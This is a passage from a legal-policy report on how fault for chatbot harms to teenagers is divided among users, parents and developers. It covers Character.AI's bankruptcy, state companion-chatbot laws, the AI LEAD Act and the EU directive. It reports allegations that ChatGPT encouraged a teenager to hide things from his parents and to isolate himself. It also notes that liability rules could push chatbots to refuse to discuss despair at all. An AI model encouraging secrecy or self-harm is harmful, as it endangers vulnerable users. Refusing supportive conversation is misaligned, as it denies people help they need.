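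The experiment probably made such changes less likely than in a jury room. Participants had already divided the fault twice, and the researchers reminded them of their previous answers, so a large change would have looked inconsistent. For contributory negligence, only 23 per cent of the relevant records gave the victim between 1 and 20 per cent of the fault, the range in which the researchers expected jurors to be tempted to reduce the victim's share to zero. An earlier study of real verdicts, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries in states with a 51 per cent bar were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim than juries in states without a bar, but other differences between the states could explain that result.

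### How far do these results apply to children?

None of the experiment's four cases involved a child, a parent or self-harm, and the victim and the user were always different people. In most of the chatbot suits, the user is also the victim, so any blame that jurors moved from the chatbot to that person, whether as user or as victim, would reduce that person's damages. This could make the problem worse than it was in the experiment.

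But jurors may be more reluctant to blame a 15-year-old in distress than a man who ignored a warning about his kidneys. They might instead move the chatbot's share to the parents, an option the participants did not have. The participants also worked alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and witnesses and then try to persuade one another. The experiment gives good reason to expect that some jurors will blame the chatbot itself, but it does not show how much a family would lose as a result. Researchers could learn more by repeating it with a developer, a teenager and a parent, and including the chatbot on the list for only half of the participants.

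### A proposal for joint liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislatures make an exception to several liability for harm from generative AI. If two or more parties deployed or used an AI system without reasonable care and unintentionally caused the same indivisible injury, each would be jointly and severally liable. The victim could collect the full damages from the company even if jurors had shifted some of the blame to a user with no money. Nguyen and colleagues think jurors would be unlikely to blame an innocent company just to make it pay, because few participants altered their findings to reach a threshold.

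They cite Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability in negligence cases but keep joint liability for some kinds of pollution. They also cite a similar European Union rule on joint liability. They accept that their exception could slow innovation and be costly for small AI companies, but expect the stronger incentive to prevent harm to be worth it.

The proposal would not help a victim who had received the chatbot's share of the blame, because joint liability does not remove the deduction for the claimant's own fault. In 23 of the 97 records, the victim alone received that share. The proposal would also do little in the invented case, where the other wrongdoer is a parent who neither deployed nor used the chatbot. It would not clearly apply to the killing of Suzanne Adams, because her son acted intentionally. It would help more if a school's chatbot injured a child and the school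 could not pay, provided the legislature worded the exception to include the model's developer.

### When someone cannot pay

If the parent in the hypothetical case has no money, the developer must pay the parent's $2.5 million under joint and several liability, while under several liability the teenager goes without it. Some states instead divide an uncollectible share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a 1983 California decision that Nguyen and colleagues describe, two defendants with 10 and 40 per cent of the fault had to cover 20 and 80 per cent of the loss because the others were insolvent. In another California case that year, a claimant who was partly at fault had to absorb some of the shortfall. If a court divided the parent's $2.5 million this way, the teenager would bear $500,000 and the developer $2 million, raising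 the developer's total to $8 million.

A developer's insolvency is usually worse for the claimant, since the developer often has the largest share of fault. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

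The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's reporting on the chief executive's declaration, puts the company's computing costs at $56.1 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Only $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney paid $20 million for a licence to some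 of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims the company held, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two sales would therefore bring in at most $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts even before it pays for the bankruptcy. Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) gave 7 and 8 December as the dates of the hearing on whether to approve the sales.

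A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the bankrupt company, though usually not those against other defendants. Unless insurance covers the claim, a family with an unresolved claim is normally paid only after lenders with security over the company's assets, and shares what is left with the other unsecured creditors. If the developer in the invented case owed the teenager $6 million and unsecured creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, the teenager would get $1.2 million.

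The family also cannot rely on the new owner to pay. Character Technologies asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people injured before the sale would generally have to seek payment from the proceeds, although the new owner could still be liable for harm it causes itself. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits. Families who settled in January should be better off if the company has already paid them, but those still waiting may have to claim as creditors.

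The sale also affects the evidence. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale because the company's data includes children's chat histories. The attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Their concern is privacy, but a family that has not yet sued also needs someone to preserve its child's conversations. A court could protect both interests by ordering the new owner to keep the records while restricting how it uses them.

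The family may recover more from a solvent co-defendant than from the bankruptcy. In *Garcia*, the judge kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component. Suppose the developer's 60 per cent in the invented case were split between a bankrupt app company, with 50 per cent, and a wealthy supplier, with 10 per cent. The supplier would owe the teenager $1 million under several liability, $2.5 million under California's rule and $8.5 million under joint and several liability. Under the last rule, it would pay for most of the injury even though the jury had found it less at fault than the teenager. The California voters who passed Proposition 51 objected to results like this, but under several liability the teenager would have to recover the other $7.5 million from a bankrupt company and a parent.

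## How do new laws and proposals divide responsibility, and why?

Legislators have begun to add chatbot-specific rules to the older law that governs *Raine*. In 2026, lawmakers in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The main American laws and proposals give companies new duties or make them easier to sue. They mostly leave courts to decide how a user's or a parent's fault affects the damages, while the European Union has a rule on this.

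### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Much of the theory behind these laws comes from two American scholars. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided a loss most cheaply should bear it, because that party will pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the accidents. The economist Steven Shavell added in 1980 that both sides can often reduce a risk. If one side always pays for the whole loss, the other has no financial reason to be careful, so the law should leave some of the loss with a careless victim.

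Suppose a chatbot causes an expected loss (the cost of an injury multiplied by its probability) of $100 a year for each teenager who uses it. The developer can add a safeguard for $2 per teenager, and a parent can supervise at a cost of $10 in time.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Parent only | $10 | $70 | $80 |
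| Developer only | $2 | $40 | $42 |
| Both | $12 | $25 | $37 |

The developer can reduce harm the most for the least money, so Calabresi's approach would put the loss on the developer. But the total cost is $5 lower if the parent supervises too. Once the developer has added its safeguard, a parent who cared only about money would supervise if carelessness cost the family more than a quarter of its $40 compensation, because supervising costs $10. If supervision meant reading months of conversations and cost $20, the total with both precautions would be $47, which is $5 more than with the developer's safeguard alone, so the law should not expect the parent to supervise.

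The example assumes that compensation can make up for a child's injury, which is not how parents see it. Someone who is not deterred by death will also not be deterred by a cut in what their estate receives. Shavell's argument is more persuasive for a school that buys a chatbot, or for an adult who ignores a clear warning about a medicine.

### A conversation at two in the morning

Suppose a 16-year-old writes to a chatbot at two in the morning that he plans to end his life. He knows how he feels, but his judgment may be at its worst. His parents are asleep, though they could have scheduled quiet hours if they knew the chatbot had that feature. Only the developer's system receives the message. It can change its reply within seconds, but it can't determine for certain whether he is serious or writing a story, and it can't intervene in person.

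OpenAI knows that such conversations are common. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are hard to detect and measure, but it would be difficult to call them unforeseeable even if the true figure were much lower.

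In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that a new version of its model gave acceptable replies in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI could make that change for every user at once, and no parent could have made it. Human review is more expensive, because spending ten minutes on each of 1.2 million people a week would take 200,000 hours, or about 5,000 full-time staff. A court could reasonably expect a company to improve the model's replies before it expected the company to have staff read every worrying conversation.

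The person or company that can most easily prevent the harm can also change during the night. Once the boy's mother reads an alert from OpenAI, she can do more for him than the company can, which is another reason to base a parent's share of responsibility on what the parent knew.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lawmakers wanted to preserve companies' incentive to invest in safety. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that a company will make this investment if it may have to pay for careless design or testing, and that immunity discourages it.

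The committee knew of no defendant who had won by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. It gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a discount for travel to his grandmother's funeral. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

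Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about causation and other people's fault. The legislature later added a clause to address this. Subdivision (c), as published by FindLaw, lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence "relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity". That wording is broad enough to cover both a user and a parent. California's general negligence statute, which the committee quotes, also holds people liable for carelessness except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves.

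AB 316 does little to weaken OpenAI's defense in *Raine*, because none of the five main arguments in the company's answer depends on ChatGPT having acted autonomously. The statute may matter more if jurors want to blame the chatbot itself, since a judge could cite it when telling them to treat the chatbot's conduct as the company's. But it doesn't specify who should bear any share of fault that jurors assign to the chatbot.

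### Who may sue under the companion chatbot laws?

A companion chatbot is, broadly, one that responds in a humanlike way and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) identifies California's SB 243 as the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots for minors and compares it with newer statutes in Oregon and Washington.

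| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Special rules for minors apply if the operator | Knows the user is a minor | Knows or has reason to believe it | Knows it, or directs the chatbot to minors |
| Reminders to minors that the chatbot is not human | Every three hours, with advice to take a break | Every three hours, with advice to take a break | At the start and every hour |
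| Who may sue | A person injured by a violation | A person who loses money or property or suffers another injury | An injured person, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages, which the court may increase |
| Notice to parents | Not required | Not required | Not required |

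All three states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referral to a crisis service. Oregon also requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if the user keeps expressing such thoughts. Gluck points out that the statute does not define that intervention, so a company cannot be sure whether a firmer message would be enough.

Actual damages for a death would normally be far more than the minimum of $1,000 per violation, so the minimum matters more to a user whose injury is small or hard to value. In Washington, a court may increase damages up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. But Washington's Consumer Protection Act covers injury to business or property, and the state's courts have not allowed damages for personal injury under it. A bereaved family there would probably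 still need a negligence or product liability claim.

None of the three laws requires a company to tell parents about a risk, even if a child expresses suicidal thoughts. California requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, but the disclosure goes to the user. Ordinary tort law may require more. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the failure-to-warn claim continue because Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers (Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, 2026).

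Washington comes closest to protecting the parents' role. Operators there must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults, or from promoting isolation from family and friends. The Raines allege that ChatGPT did almost exactly these things.

Gluck's comparison lists no clause on the fault of users or parents in any of the three states, so companies will probably try to raise comparative fault as a defence to these new claims. Families can cite section 483 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which disregards a claimant's carelessness if a statute places the entire responsibility for the harm on the defendant. Courts have applied this reasoning to child labour laws, which protect children from dangers they cannot be expected to avoid. A law that requires a plan for suicidal users has a similar purpose, but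 no court seems to have decided whether a user's carelessness should be disregarded under such a law too.

### Other state laws on chatbots

Colorado's governor signed HB 26-1263 on 29 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox and Shah, 2026, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*). An operator that knows a user is a minor must not offer points or rewards to encourage use, and must take feasible measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence. It must also provide management tools for the child or a parent, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. A company that provides these tools will have a better argument against a parent who knowingly ignored them.

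Since 5 November 2025, a New York law has required operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to an AI (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). In October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the new law bars 12 categories of unsafe features, including chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm. Companies must also check users' ages by more than one method, which would make it harder for them to argue that they did not know a user was a child.

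California added further laws in September 2026, including limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026) and penalties for technology companies that harm children (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026).

According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Tennessee's SB 1493 is the harshest of these laws. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, reports that the statute makes it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. Injured people can sue for $150,000. If that account is right, Tennessee has moved from penalising unsafe companionship to penalising any training of AI companions.

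How a law defines a chatbot may matter as much as its penalties. California's definition could cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because it depends on what a chatbot can do. Oregon's requires the system to remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been seeking exemptions from such rules for some of their main products. A homework aid outside the definition may still become a teenager's confidant, as ChatGPT allegedly did for Adam.

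### Colorado's split between developers and deployers

Colorado has a separate AI statute that explicitly divides fault. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 law (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). From 1 January 2027, the new law applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about a person, in areas such as employment and credit.

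Section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The section creates no new joint and several liability. It also voids contracts that would make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination, so a large developer cannot use its bargaining power to shift that cost to a small customer.

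These rules apply only to discrimination suits, and the law firm Finnegan notes that the statute excludes consumer chat tools not meant for such decisions, so the rules will not help decide a case like *Raine*. The section also leaves the claimant's own fault to existing law. Its division of responsibility would be reasonable for a school that offers a tutor built on another company's model, since the school would answer for how it used the tutor and the developer for the uses it promoted. But a developer might try to escape liability by describing the intended use very narrowly, even if it could foresee that lonely pupils would talk to the tutor about other things.

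### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a federal product liability bill for AI in September 2025. In a statement published by Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin said the bill would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It gained more co-sponsors in March 2026 but has had no roll-call vote, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation.

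The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products, which would end the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a service. Several of its clauses affect users and children:

- Misuse. Under section 101(a)(4), a developer is strictly liable for a system that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". OpenAI could not defeat that claim merely by showing that Adam broke its rules.
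- Obvious dangers. A developer need not warn about an open and obvious risk, but section 101(c)(4)(B) presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. The lighter company BIC won a warning claim because the adults already knew the danger. This bill asks about the user instead, so a parent's knowledge would probably not be enough.
- Terms of use. Section 201 would make it impossible to enforce terms that waive rights, unreasonably limit liability or rule out a forum. Character.AI's $100 limit would probably be void, and so might its arbitration clause.
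- Time limits. A claimant has four years from discovering the harm and its cause, and the period does not run while the claimant is a minor.

The bill also defines "deployer" to include anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. Under section 102, a deployer who intentionally misuses a system and harms the claimant is liable as if they were its developer. The accused gunman in the Florida State University case could therefore count as a deployer. The clause makes little sense for a teenager who hurts himself, because he would be both the deployer and the claimant.

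A business that only offers someone else's chatbot gets more protection. The court must dismiss the business from the suit if the developer is a party and can pay, unless the business modified or misused the system. If the developer is insolvent, the business may have to pay everything the developer would have owed. This would help a family injured by a bankrupt developer's model, but it might also make schools wary of buying from small companies.

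If both are at fault, section 302(c) makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because liability limited to each defendant's own portion is several, not joint and several. In the invented case with $10 million in damages, the choice between the two rules made a difference of $2.5 million.

The bill doesn't address fault by the claimant or a parent. It overrides state law only where the two conflict, so a judge might apply a state's comparative fault rules or might decide that Congress left them out on purpose. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence to the bill. Critics have focused on a different provision, which would apply the law to suits filed after enactment even if the harm occurred earlier. National Law Review notes that this raises concerns about fairness and due process, because companies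 could not have known the rules when they designed the product.

Other federal proposals are at an earlier stage. Senator Blackburn's office has published a draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* Act, whose first title would place a duty of care on chatbot developers. A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

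### Does a parent's lapse count under the EU directive?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, and a company cannot limit this liability by contract. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

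Under Article 13(1), a company's liability does not fall because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage, but Article 13(2) lets a court reduce or refuse compensation because of the fault of the injured person or of "any person for whom the injured person is responsible".

Suppose a 15-year-old in France is injured after months of conversation with a defective chatbot, and his mother ignored signs of trouble. In the boy's own claim, his mother looks like a third party. He is not responsible for her, so the second paragraph does not apply and her lapse should not reduce his compensation. The company may still be able to seek a contribution from her, because the directive leaves that to national law.

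If the mother instead claims for a loss of her own, where national law allows it, her carelessness is the claimant's fault and can reduce the award. Her son's carelessness might also reduce it, since he is a person for whom she is responsible. The result is much the same as under the American rule that a parent's fault counts only in the parent's own claim, except that the directive lacks California's exception for noneconomic damages. If the invented $10 million case arose under the directive, the developer could ask for a reduction for the teenager's 15 per cent but not for the parent's 25 per cent. It would then owe $8.5 million, as under joint and several liability.

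National courts could complicate this. German courts, for example, have sometimes counted a legal representative's carelessness against a child who already had a contract or similar relationship with the defendant. A chatbot company might argue that its terms of use created such a relationship. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the first paragraph of Article 13, and the EU's Court of Justice might have to settle the question.

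The directive also draws its own distinction between products and expression. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could cite that case if one wrong answer caused the injury. Its argument would be weaker if the injury came from the chatbot's memory, flattery or failure to respond to danger, because these are features of the software.

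The date excludes older products, so the directive could not have applied to the version of ChatGPT that Adam used. But the directive treats a substantial modification, which can include a software update, as a new product. A company that launches a new model in 2027 will probably be unable to argue that its chatbot has been on the market since 2022.

### The case for a statutory duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require chatbot developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to show reasonable care by testing their products for child safety and publishing the results. The group calls this approach "prevention first" and would reserve lawsuits for when prevention fails.

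The group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon. Companies followed only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, according to reporting it cites, and they earn more when people talk to a chatbot for longer. The number of children involved makes this urgent. In a survey the group cites, 86 per cent of those aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI, 24 per cent of them daily. The group also believes that compulsory testing could have caught the failures in crisis conversations that led Common Sense Media to rate ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk.

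A statute would settle the question of a company's duty of care to its users everywhere, whether or not a chatbot is a product. Conway found in *Garcia* that the company already owed its user this duty, but hers was one trial judge's ruling under Florida law, and California's highest court refused to impose a duty on the pastors in *Nally*. A statute would also take effect before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence suit has to wait for an injury.

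A duty of care would not by itself divide the loss. A jury could find that OpenAI breached the duty and still assign a share of the loss to the user or the parents. Congress would need to add a rule on dividing the loss, and the EU's protection for a child's own claim would be an obvious candidate.

### Speech, cost and lost help

In *Garcia*, Character Technologies supported its First Amendment argument by comparing the suit to earlier, dismissed suits over music, films, television and video games, according to the motion that Rinkerman reproduces. In one case, from 2002, a mother alleged that the game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut held that the game was not a product, because the alleged harm came from its ideas.

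Unlike a video game, a chatbot can learn a user's name and write to him about his family, but the free speech objection still has some force against the newer statutes. Oregon forbids statements to minors that simulate emotional dependence, and Gluck warns that such rules may raise First Amendment concerns. Rules about age checks, crisis referrals and testing are safer from this objection because they depend less on which ideas a chatbot expresses.

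Start-ups are mainly concerned about cost. Engine argues that letting individuals sue drives up costs and invites bad-faith claims against small companies. A company with ten employees may settle a weak claim because a defence would cost more, while OpenAI can afford to fight. Damages fixed per violation increase the pressure to settle, because they can add up without anyone proving a large injury. This argument is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, since a court can consider what a precaution costs. It also does not explain why an injured teenager should bear the loss to save a small company money.

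In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) proposes that parents take the lead. They could mark a child's device once with a "trustworthy child flag", which apps with age-restricted content would have to check, and then choose the time limits and filters that suit their family. Ambrose opposes bans for minors, compulsory age checks for everyone, content restrictions and time limits set by law because they would cut children off from a chatbot's benefits or inconvenience adults.

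This approach respects differences between families and collects less personal data than age checks. But it protects only the children whose parents switch it on, and the evidence on parental controls so far gives little reason to expect that most parents will.

Calabresi's theory provides a better argument for caution about holding developers liable than the one about parents. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for every harmful conversation but receives nothing for the suicides that a kind and sensible reply prevents. Refusing to discuss despair at all could therefore be its cheapest choice, even if a longer conversation would do more good than harm. A negligence rule reduces this danger because a company that responds carefully does not have to pay.

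Even so, Ambrose does not want to leave the most serious conversations to parents, and recommends that lawmakers address those in which children express suicidal thoughts. Such conversations are also the most urgent part of the duty that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.
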